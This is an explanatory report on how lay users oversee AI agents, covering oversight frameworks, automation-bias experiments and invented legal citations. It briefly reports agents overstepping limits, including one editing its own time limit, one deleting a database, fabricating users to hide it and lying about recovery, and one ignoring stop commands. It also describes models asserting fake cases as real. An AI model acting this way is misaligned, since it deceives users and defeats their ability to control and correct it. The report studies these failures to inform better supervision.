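# How Non-Experts Supervise AI Agents in Legal, Financial and Scientific Work

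## What is left for a supervisor who cannot check the answer?

An AI agent is a software system that takes a goal in ordinary language, plans how to reach it and carries out the plan over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a set of files or a programming environment. Agents now draft court filings, plan pensions and analyse experiments for people who could not have done the work themselves. Those people remain responsible for the result, as when a litigant signs a filing or a saver moves money. A non-expert supervisor, or lay user, is someone who has to accept, correct or stop AI work without the training to do it or fully judge it. Research on what such a supervisor can accomplish draws on decades of work on automation in cockpits and power stations, and on newer experiments in how people take advice from AI.

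In the August 2026 blog post *I was the tax office's unpaid clerk*, a taxpayer in Bavaria describes a weekend of tax work as an unpaid shift for the state's tax administration, and recounts deciding to delegate it to Claude Cowork, an agent from Anthropic. Some of the work turned out to be impossible to delegate. Anyone who hands over a tax return gets back sorted papers and a column of figures, and then has to decide whether to submit them. They can see that the form is complete, but not whether the law allows a particular deduction, which is probably why they wanted help.

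*If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes* (Shibu, 2026) reports an Adobe survey in which 26% of US workers planned to use AI to help file their taxes, up from 11% a year earlier. In CPA Practice Advisor's *People Are Using AI to Do Their Taxes*, an accountant acknowledges that AI is a solution for people who find the tax system hard, but says it is "sometimes wrong in ways they cannot detect". Accountants often see such returns only after the tax authority has sent a letter.

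### From a goal to finished work

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe an agent as two parts working together. A large language model interprets the user's goal, splits it into steps, and revises the plan as errors and gaps turn up. An action layer carries out the steps through tools, memory and outside services. At the end the user has an output and a trace, a record of what the agent did.

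A user might give an agent a one-sentence goal, such as preparing a tax return from the documents in a folder. The agent's plan would be to list the documents, pull out the amounts, sort them into categories and fill in the form. The user never said whether a laptop counts as a work expense, or what to do about a receipt too faded to read, so the agent has to decide. Passi and Singh call this delegated discretion, as distinct from delegated action, because the user has handed over the judgment about how to do the job along with the job itself. They call the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. It can arise between the goal and the plan, or between the plan and its execution. When Sakana AI tested its research agent, The AI Scientist, some experiments ran past their time limit. TheAI Scientist tried to edit the code to extend the limit,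 when it should have looked for a way to make the experiment run faster.

*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes an investor who faced the same gap from the user's side while building software on a contacts database with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had written his key constraints in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records and fabricated four thousand users to cover the damage. When he asked whether he could get the data back, the agent falsely said no.

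His question was reasonable, but it only produced more output from the system whose work was in doubt. Verification means checking work against something other than the claims of the AI that produced it. Trying to restore the database would have been verification, as would reading the tax code or calling an accountant in the taxpayer's case. Deference means accepting the AI's answer without checking it. This can be sensible if the system is nearly always right and the user knows little.

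Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, case by case. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, note that people in experiments often fail to do this. Some override too many recommendations, while others fall into overreliance, either accepting wrong output or delegating more than the system's reliability warrants. Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over evidence against it, makes overreliance more likely.

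### Four checks, and who can do them

A finished document contains several kinds of claims, which take different skills to test. Supervisors can divide the testing into four checks, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Check | Law | Personal finance | Science | Can a lay user do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence: does the cited thing exist? | Find the cited case in a court database | Look up the recommended fund by name and identification number | Find the cited paper on the journal's site | Usually |
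| Support: does it say what the document claims? | Read whether the court decided what the brief attributes to it | Compare the fee in the plan with the fund's own fact sheet | Compare the effect quoted in the draft with the one in the paper | Often, if the claim is a figure or a plain statement |
| Method: did the agent do the work properly? | Judge whether the argument applies the law now in force in that court | Judge whether a pension projection treats inflation, fees and tax correctly | Judge whether an analysis averages each animal's data before it compares conditions | Seldom |
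| Fit: does the result suit this case? | Judge whether the argument meets this litigant's facts and aims | Judge whether the plan suits someone who needs the money in two years | Judge whether the statistical test suits the way this experiment collected its data | In part |

A supervisor can confirm that a cited case exists and still miss that it doesn't support the claim. Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* describes Dela Torre, who represented herself in court and relied on ChatGPT. One filing cited "Carr v. Gateway" as a 2013 federal ruling that the computer company Gateway could not force a dispute under ERISA, the American law on employee benefits, into arbitration. Nippon, the opposing party, looked up the citation and called the case a hallucination. A case of that name does exist, and Gateway did lose on arbitration in it, but it was a consumer case that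 the Supreme Court of Illinois decided in 2011. Someone who searched for the name online would have found a real case and might well have stopped there. Reading its first page would have shown that the filing had the court, year and area of law wrong, and that takes patience more than legal training. A lawyer would have to judge whether a consumer ruling from Illinois could still help in a federal benefits dispute.

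Tax errors can be divided in a similar way. Experts cited by Shibu complain that chatbots misread digits on tax documents and give misinformed advice. A taxpayer can catch a misread digit by comparing the form with the original document. But if the agent copied every digit correctly and applied the wrong rule, she will find no discrepancy and be falsely reassured.

Most lay users have trouble checking an agent's method. A flawed method may leave no sign in the output, and the output may even be correct. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent used one fruit fly to represent a whole group and still produced figures within the accepted tolerance. To find that kind of fault, a user has to look at the steps and have some idea of what they should have been.

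Fit comes last in the table, but a lay user knows half of it, her own circumstances and preferences, better than anyone else. She knows that she is about to change jobs, or that she would rather settle than win. An expert would have to ask, and an agent may not have asked. But she often doesn't know the rule that makes a fact matter, so she may not realise that the job change bears on the pension plan. She should therefore describe her circumstances freely, both to the agent and to any professional who reviews its work, without trying to guess which are relevant.

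### Why a pause button is not enough

When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told customers "you're always in control". The agent would ask permission before consequential actions, and users could interrupt it at any point. Passi and Singh question that promise and describe four things a user would need for it to hold. The first is knowledge of what the system can and cannot do and how it tends to fail. The second is observation, a view of the agent's actions, assumptions and sources that the user can interpret. The third is control, such as limits on the files and tools the agent may touch. The fourth is intervention, the ability to pause, redirect or undo the work before errors compound. Intervention depends on the other three, but builders tend to supply it first because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what an agent has done.

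People who have the controls but lack the knowledge may intervene on the basis of wrong information. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how this happened in 1979, during the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the auxiliary pumps that the automatic system had started. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

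A lay user who watches an agent work on her pension has the same difficulty with less training. She can pause the agent at any time, but she can't tell from the screen when she should, and once she has paused it she has to decide what to change. Sometimes the agent also fails to stop when told. Huang describes a researcher at Meta who gave an agent access to her email and told it to suggest deletions but take no action until she said so. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. She knew exactly what was going wrong, but the stop commands she sent from her phone had no effect, and the deletions ended only when she killed the process by hand.

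In an approval request, the agent pauses and asks its user to allow an action. Huang points out that a person can approve every operation in a long sequence without ever having approved its outcome. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that people who face many such requests stop paying close attention to them.

Passi and Singh also sort oversight by when it happens. Steering comes before the run, when the user sets limits, supplies context and perhaps goes over the plan with the agent. Monitoring happens during the run, while there is still time to change course. Auditing comes afterwards and uses the output and the trace to reconstruct what the agent did.

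Steering is the most promising of these practices for a lay user, but only up to a point. Anyone can forbid an agent to send, pay or delete, but specifying the method takes knowledge a lay user lacks. Even the biologists in the fieldwork argued about how much to write into a prompt, because a sparse one left the agent to supply the method and a full one risked doing the scientific part of the task for it. Monitoring requires the user to interpret a fast-moving record quickly. Auditing allows more time, but traces can be very long. Passi and Singh warn against asking the agent to explain itself instead, because such explanations are often incomplete or wrong.

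The evidence comes only from experts in a single field, so it cannot show how often oversight fails among lay users. But it is a fairly strong sign that the task is hard, because these scientists had designed the tests themselves and still accepted a faulty analysis at first glance.

*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar where one group of researchers held that an effective overseer needs sufficient control over the system, suitable access to the relevant facts, and fitting intentions for the role. Passi and Singh's framework doesn't include intentions, but they matter for private users. A taxpayer who oversees her own return, for example, has a financial interest in the result. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that whoever approves AI output should not be the person who benefits from it, but a taxpayer working alone can't separate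 those roles the way an office can.

### Who answers for the failure

After Three Mile Island, early news coverage blamed human error. Elish argues that the operators had become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human may take the moral and legal blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation and the designers and managers behind it. Elish objects that the operators were blamed out of proportion to the control they had, though she doesn't claim that they made no mistakes.

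The four checks offer a way to apply this to lay users without excusing every error. A litigant who cites a case that does not exist has skipped a search she could have made, and it seems fair to hold her responsible. If the case is real and the quotation accurate, but the argument is unsound for reasons only a specialist would see, a court can learn from her signature who is liable but very little about who could have prevented the error.

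Passi and Singh conclude that oversight should be shared among users, builders and deployers (the organisations that bring agents into their work). Builders decide what a user can see and limit, so they should let users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it, and give novices alerts and short summaries where an expert would want the full trace. Deployers decide whether anyone has the time, training and authority to act on what they find. They should secure access to logs before an incident, say who may halt an agent, and identify the expertise a review requires. The user is left with tasks she can do, such as setting boundaries and reporting what looks wrong.

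Mitchell, Passi and colleagues doubt that better tools will make all this unnecessary. They accept that tools are part of the answer, but argue that users rarely engage with explanations in detail and that no interface prevents fatigue in a long session. They also concede that people may dislike systems that slow them down for their own good.

A harder problem for the proposal is that many lay users have no deployer to set aside review time or hire a domain expert. According to a legal talk that Langer and colleagues summarise, the EU's AI Act does not require private end-users to carry out oversight. The speaker left open what should apply where no deployer exists. These users' work may get no independent review until it reaches the tax office or a judge.

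### When supervision beats leaving the answer alone

All of this assumes that a supervisor improves the result. She may also make it worse, and simple arithmetic shows when. Let *a* be the share of answers that the AI gets right by itself. Let *k* be the chance that the supervisor keeps a right answer, and *c* the chance that she corrects a wrong one. A right final answer can come about in two ways. Either the AI was right and she left it alone, or the AI was wrong and she fixed it:

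supervised accuracy = *ak* + (1 − *a*)*c*

Without her, accuracy is *a*. She improves on that only if *ak* + (1 − *a*)*c* > *a*. Subtracting *ak* from both sides gives (1 − *a*)*c* > *a*(1 − *k*), so the errors she repairs must outnumber the right answers she spoils. Dividing by 1 − *a* gives the condition on her skill:

*c* > [*a* / (1 − *a*)] × (1 − *k*)

This deference test restates how Schoeffer and colleagues calculate final accuracy in yes-or-no decisions. They add the share of decisions in which people follow right advice to the share in which people override wrong advice. They call it complementarity when this accuracy is higher than the AI's alone.

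Suppose a careful supervisor spoils only 2% of right answers, so that *k* = 0.98. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the threshold is 3 × 0.02, so she helps if she corrects more than 6% of its errors. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the threshold rises to 19 × 0.02, or 38%. She is just as careful, but there are now 95 right answers in every hundred for her to spoil and only five wrong ones to correct. At 99%, she lowers accuracy even if she corrects every error, because she spoils about two answers in a hundred and the AI gets only one wrong.

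*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) provides real values for the formula. In the study, 240 people who were not professional car dealers or appraisers judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI. Three automotive experts had determined the right answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right on exactly 75%. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict kept 67.8% of its right answers and overrode 43.8% of its wrong ones. They were correct 61.8% of the time, well below the AI alone. With *k* at 67.8%, they would have had to correct about 97% of the AI's errors to match its accuracy.

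Fuller displays, which gave separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications and explained each one, raised accuracy somewhat, to 66.9%. Accuracy rose because participants agreed more often in general. They kept 77.4% of right answers, but the share of wrong answers they overrode fell to 35.4%. Judging a car price is much simpler than reviewing an agent's work, and most people have some opinion about cars. A supervisor with no opinion of her own would probably override less often, which would raise *k* and very likely lower *c*.

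A lay user can still pass this test if she rejects an answer only when a check finds a definite fault, such as a case that is not in the database or a fee that differs from the fact sheet. The car buyers failed because they overrode on a hunch. A user who waits for a definite fault will rarely overturn a right answer. With *k* at 0.999, the threshold for an AI that is right 95% of the time drops from 38% to about 2%. She can clear that with existence and support checks, provided that the errors they detect make up more than a very small share of all errors.

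The formula treats all errors as equal, but some do more harm than others. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) measures decisions by expected payoff, which can account for that difference. Suppose an error she repairs would have done ten times as much harm as a right answer she spoils. The 38% threshold then falls to 3.8%, and a supervisor who looks useless on accuracy alone can be worth having. Weighting errors by harm can also lower her value, if she reliably catches spelling mistakes but misses the unlawful deduction.

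*c* also combines two abilities, rejecting a wrong answer and finding the right one. In a yes-or-no task such as the car prices, rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one, but most legal and financial questions have many possible answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment on 122 questions where the model had low confidence. When its suggestion was wrong, 61.0% of participants adopted it anyway, and only 28.9% of those who rejected it were right. If that last figure also held for an AI that is right 95% of the time, with *k* at 0.98, a supervisor who spotted every error would still correct fewer than the 38% of errors she needs to. The formula leaves out her option to give no answer yet. She can hold the filing back until a lawyer has read it, though she would have to pay the lawyer and might miss a deadline.

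## Why do people accept wrong answers from a machine?

How often a supervisor keeps a machine's right answers and corrects its wrong ones depends on what she knows, how the machine words its answer, how much time she has and how often the machine has been right before. In the deference test, both rates are fixed. Psychologists have studied what changes them for decades, first in aviation and later in medicine, mostly under the name of automation bias.

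*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes Mosier and colleagues' definition of automation bias, the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This leads to commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, and omission errors, in which she misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. A taxpayer makes a commission error if she claims a deduction that her agent wrongly proposed, and an omission error if she leaves out a foreign bank account because the agent never asked about one.

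Omissions are probably the greater danger for a lay user. Existence and support checks only cover what is on the page, so they can't reveal a missing account. But wrong suggestions are easier to stage in an experiment than missing ones, and nearly all the figures below concern errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong suggestion.

### Attention, shortcuts and fluent prose

One explanation is that people run out of attention. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that operators with several things to do look less often at whatever the machine is handling. They found this in both novices and experts, and practice did not eliminate it. According to *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, complexity and fatigue also make it worse. People often use an agent to free themselves for other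 tasks, so their attention is usually divided while they supervise it.

People also accept a machine's answers to save effort. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes an argument by Skitka and colleagues that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to work through everything they have. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to limited time and mental capacity. When a task demands more than someone can process, she may accept the output by default. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify. This is a problem for lay users, who find most answers hard to verify.

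A third explanation is that people think the machine knows better. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) tested psychology students on hard two-choice questions about physics, probability and logic. The students then discussed some of the questions with an adviser, either a language model or a person, who argued for an assigned answer. They relied on the language model 83% of the time and on human advisers 65% of the time. The model may have argued better, so the gap does not prove that the students thought it knew better. But they relied on it heavily from the start, and only evidence of its mistakes made them rely on it less.

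Language models can also present errors as convincingly as facts. Ibrahim and colleagues note that readers take citations, orderly structure and assertive phrasing as signs of expertise, and that models tend to agree with their users. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent language increases automation bias, but notes that none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

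In one student experiment, Jones and colleagues took the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. Some students then talked for up to five minutes with a model that argued for the wrong answer, while others saw only a single line presenting that answer as correct. The conversation persuaded 42% to give up their correct answer, compared with 17% for the single line. The conversation supplied arguments as well as polish, so the difference can't be attributed to fluency alone. Across the experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

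### What the older studies measured

Most of the older medical figures come from studies of experts. One common measure is the negative consultation, in which a clinician judges a case correctly, then changes her mind after seeing wrong advice. A 2012 systematic review by Goddard and colleagues reported rates of 6% to 11% across several medical fields. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites that range along with a meta-analysis in which wrong advice raised the likelihood of an incorrect clinical judgment by 26%. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a false automated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

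A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. All of them had the image in front of them and the training to read it. The researchers simulated the product and chose its error rate, so the figures do not predict what would happen in a clinic, but they do show that people don't always check an answer even when they can.

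*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people working with an AI to each working alone. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two. It did worse in tasks that involved making decisions, while results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating content. The combination outperformed both when people were stronger than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

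A lay supervisor is on the unfavourable side of both divisions, since she has to decide whether to accept work from a system that knows more than she does. Comparing a person and an AI working together with the AI alone sets a high bar, though, because they can fall short of it and still do much better than the person would have done by herself. Someone who could not have written a legal brief at all may reasonably care more about how much the AI improves on what she could do alone.

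### What people do with a wrong suggestion

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested lay people on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first of three experiments, 359 people tried seven such puzzles, and two thirds of them could consult ChatGPT in a window beside the question. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, each with a short explanation.

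Participants opened the chat on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. The 79.8% figure overstates the harm because many would have made the same mistake unaided, so accuracy is a better measure. People without the chat solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, so the wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

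The chat also made people more confident in their answers, with average confidence of 77.0% with it and 65.3% without it. Yet about half of the chat's answers were wrong, and people who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. This matters for supervision because a person who feels sure has little reason to check the answer.

Wrong advice from AI can worsen diagnostic reasoning even among doctors trained to evaluate its output. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan took part in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of its output. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians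 Wrong*. The group given unaltered recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. The other group, whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of the six cases, averaged 73.3%. Because the other three cases had no planted errors, the drop on the faulty ones was presumably about twice the overall difference of 11.6 percentage points.

Rosbach and colleagues studied pathologists who worked with a real image-recognition system that made its own mistakes. Twenty-eight experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the system's estimate on the screen. Their estimates improved on average. But in 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, experts followed the system across the 25% threshold that a sample must reach for direct DNA sequencing. They moved to the correct side 29 times and to the wrong side 38 times.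 The study's automation bias rate of 7% counts those 38 cases as a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the system was right, so the rate among wrong suggestions must be higher.

A wrong number can also influence people who don't adopt it outright. This is the anchoring effect, in which an initial piece of information pulls later estimates towards it. Researchers often measure the pull as a weight of advice:

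weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, sees a suggestion of 40% and settles on 30%, she has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the advice, which gives it a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it in full. The pathologists averaged 0.51 on a version of this measure that always falls between 0 and 1, whereas people typically move only about 30% of the way towards outside advice. They gave less weight to the system's estimate when it was poor, but it still influenced them. A saver who distrusts an agent's pension forecast may therefore still settle on a figure too close to it. She may also have no first estimate of her own to limit the forecast's influence.

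The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of AI risks, concludes that early evidence links reliance on AI tools to automation bias and weaker critical thinking. The experiments support a firmer conclusion about automation bias, at least for short tasks, because researchers decided at random who got wrong advice, and the people who got it did worse. But experiments lasting an hour or so cannot show whether years of use weaken critical thinking.

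### Does it matter who is judging?

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compares studies that disagreed about automation bias. Nine found it and four did not. In all four that did not, experts did tasks from their own field. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them for judgments in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. When some bias did appear among experts doing realistic work, it was much weaker. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly.

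The experts may have done better because they had more at stake, but they also knew more. The distinction matters for a taxpayer, who has a great deal at stake and very little training. She should do much better than an online worker if having more at stake protects people from accepting wrong answers, but she may not if the protection comes from knowledge.

There is good evidence that knowledge helps. In the mammography experiment, the more experienced radiologists lost far less accuracy. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, found that a higher level of training cut the odds of automation bias by about 90%, though the small sample makes the size of that effect very uncertain. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay participants recruited online on decisions about tutoring.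 Wrong suggestions misled both groups, but the lay participants relied on them more. The two groups may also have differed in motivation, so this comparison, too, can't isolate the effect of knowledge.

Shaw and Nave's third experiment is more informative about motivation. Some of its 450 online participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% among participants who got neither the reward nor the feedback. That is a large improvement, but people with money at stake still followed more than half of the wrong advice they consulted. Motivation also made them better at the puzzles, but their accuracy was still only 45.5% when the chat was set to be wrong, compared with 64.2% on a puzzle they had to solve without it.

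Laboratory findings may not carry over to ordinary work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases for specialists. The trial found no systematic difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and the notes of those who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but doctors may still have accepted a wrong suggestion now and then, since a few such cases would hardly change the overall pattern of the notes.

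### Rejecting good advice

People also reject advice that is right. Researchers call this underreliance, or algorithm aversion when it reflects a distrust of machines. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute underreliance to overconfidence, earlier machine errors and systems whose workings people can't interpret.

In an early study of experts using language models, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 physicians access to a model and left the others with conventional resources. Access did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with conventional resources and also outscored those who could consult it, so the physicians who had access did not use much of the help it could have given.

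In the study by Mishra and colleagues, lay people judging car prices overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so about 68% of their overrides rejected correct advice. The AI was right three quarters of the time, so random overrides would have rejected correct advice 75% of the time. The participants were only slightly better than chance at finding the AI's errors.

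Someone who can't tell good advice from bad can easily make both mistakes, accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice. Encouraging her to trust the AI will reduce her unnecessary overrides but let more errors through, and warning her to be sceptical will have the opposite effect.

### Deadlines and responsibility

In the second experiment by Shaw and Nave, time pressure harmed people's own reasoning but did not make them noticeably more likely to follow wrong advice. Some of the 485 lay participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle. Without the chat, their accuracy was 32.6%, compared with 46.9% for people with no time limit. But the two groups followed wrong advice at nearly the same rate, 72.3% and 74.6%.

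The pathologists showed a similar pattern when they had ten seconds per image. Rosbach and colleagues counted 19 negative consultations in each condition, but the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With the countdown, they also gave the system's estimate more weight in general. A countdown does not closely resemble a filing deadline, which usually leaves time for some checks and forces people to choose which ones to skip.

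Responsibility seems to help, at least in simulated flight. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, describes experiments in which people showed less automation bias when they were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Working in a crew made no difference, so asking a spouse or friend to check as well may not help. Participants who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than those who did not receive this instruction. Still, instruction may only reduce the bias. Parasuraman and Manzey had concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent it, and the physicians in Pakistan had received 20 hours of training.

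The result on responsibility may not fully apply to lay users. Someone flying a simulator can act on a sense of responsibility by checking another instrument. A self-represented litigant (someone without a lawyer) is fully responsible for what she signs, so she has a strong motive to check the argument, but she has no way to judge it.

### Why a better system can be harder to supervise

The student experiments also show that a model's good record can lead people to accept its mistakes. Jones and colleagues gave some students a model that was right four times in a row and others a model that was wrong four times in a row. Some of the students were told the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the model always argued against a correct answer that the student was confident in. Among students who had received feedback, 67% gave up their correct answer if the model had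 been right before, compared with 21% if it had been wrong. Feedback made students less likely to be misled by the unreliable model, but more likely to accept a rare mistake from the reliable one.

Without feedback, the model's record had no significant effect on how many participants gave way to it (38% with the good record, 48% with the bad one). Many lay users also lack feedback. Someone who follows a pension plan may wait twenty years to learn how it turned out, and even then she won't know whether the result came from the plan or the markets. The researchers told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie, so ordinary assistants may persuade fewer people of falsehoods, though they can sound just as sure when they make a mistake.

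Trusting a system with a good record is sensible, but each improvement in the system makes checking its answers less rewarding. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and catches half of all errors. If one answer in five is wrong, the user finds an error for every 100 minutes of checking. If one in a hundred is wrong, she finds one for every 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours. Most people would stop checking long before that, and for small matters they would be right to. But the same user will then miss the one error that makes her lose a case or her savings. She has also seen so few mistakes that she has hardly learned to recognize them.

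The errors that remain may also be harder for a non-expert supervisor to catch. As systems stop inventing cases and misreading digits, existence and support checks will find fewer errors, and mistakes of method and fit will probably make up more of what is left. She can partly protect herself by deciding which items she will always check, based on how much harm an error would do. If she decides this before she sees the work, her choice won't depend on whether an answer looks suspicious.

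## How did invented citations get into court filings, and are they declining?

An invented citation refers to a case, paper or other source that does not exist. The fullest public record of them comes from the courts, because opposing lawyers look up each other's cases and judges publish what they find. Lawyers have filed invented citations hundreds of times, even though anyone can search for a case by name online.

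### How a language model makes up a case

A language model predicts likely text from patterns in its training data, and legal citations follow a standard format. An American citation gives two party names, a volume number, an abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page, a court and a year. The best-known invented citation, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd., 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)", has all of these parts. A model trained on many airline cases can combine a passenger's surname, an airline and numbers in the right range into a citation for a case that doesn't exist.

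Training data repeat the correct details of a famous case so often that the most likely text is usually also true. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) explain in *Hallucination-Free?* that the data may contain little or nothing about an obscure case, and the model can then produce a year that only sounds realistic. The reader sees an equally confident sentence in both cases. The paper cites earlier research in which general-purpose models gave false answers to 58% to 82% of legal queries.

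Asking a model for cases that support a position adds to the problem, because the model can produce text that looks like such cases whether or not any exist.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had missed the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. Schwartz had always practised in state courts and did not know this area of law, and his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family, and thought it was a kind of "super search engine".

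According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca*, Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing, and got a general answer without any cases. When he then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, ChatGPT made them up. He quoted its excerpts without having the full text of any of the decisions. Since Schwartz could not practise in that federal court, his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had read it for flow and grammar but had not looked at any of the cases, and they filed it on 1 March.

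Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. Mata's lawyers did not withdraw or explain the filing. The judge also searched for the cases, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies of the decisions. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about such errors, records that the copies the lawyers then filed had also come from ChatGPT. The copies were only excerpts, and LoDuca's statement attributed them to an unnamed "online database".

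A patient lay reader could have found errors in the invented opinions. The Varghese opinion begins with a woman suing over the death of George Varghese, then turns into a complaint by a man named Anish Varghese, who lost his seat on an overbooked flight. It breaks off without a conclusion. Another invented opinion cites itself as precedent.

Schwartz admitted on 25 May that the cases came from ChatGPT, three weeks after Judge Castel had ordered LoDuca to show why he should not be punished. On 22 June 2023, Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reported that they also had to write to every judge named as an author of the invented opinions. Castel penalized them because he found they had acted in bad faith, and he wrote that things would have looked quite different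 if the lawyers had come clean soon after Avianca questioned the cases.

Castel attached the Varghese text to his opinion as an appendix. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main American legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, took in the full text along with his opinion and added links to the citations inside it. Within days they replaced the text with an image.

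### Why trained lawyers failed an easy check

Schwartz had checked whether Varghese existed by looking up its citation on free websites, and found nothing. He told the court he had assumed the case was unpublished, on appeal, or hard to obtain. He had also found two of ChatGPT's other cases on his firm's research service, which may have reassured him. Varghese did not exist, as the failed search suggested, but he explained the result away because he thought ChatGPT could only find cases, not create them.

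At some point he also asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was real, and it replied that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and Lexis. Castel found contradictions in the lawyer's accounts of when and why he had asked. The reply did not verify the case, because it came from the same system that had produced the citation.

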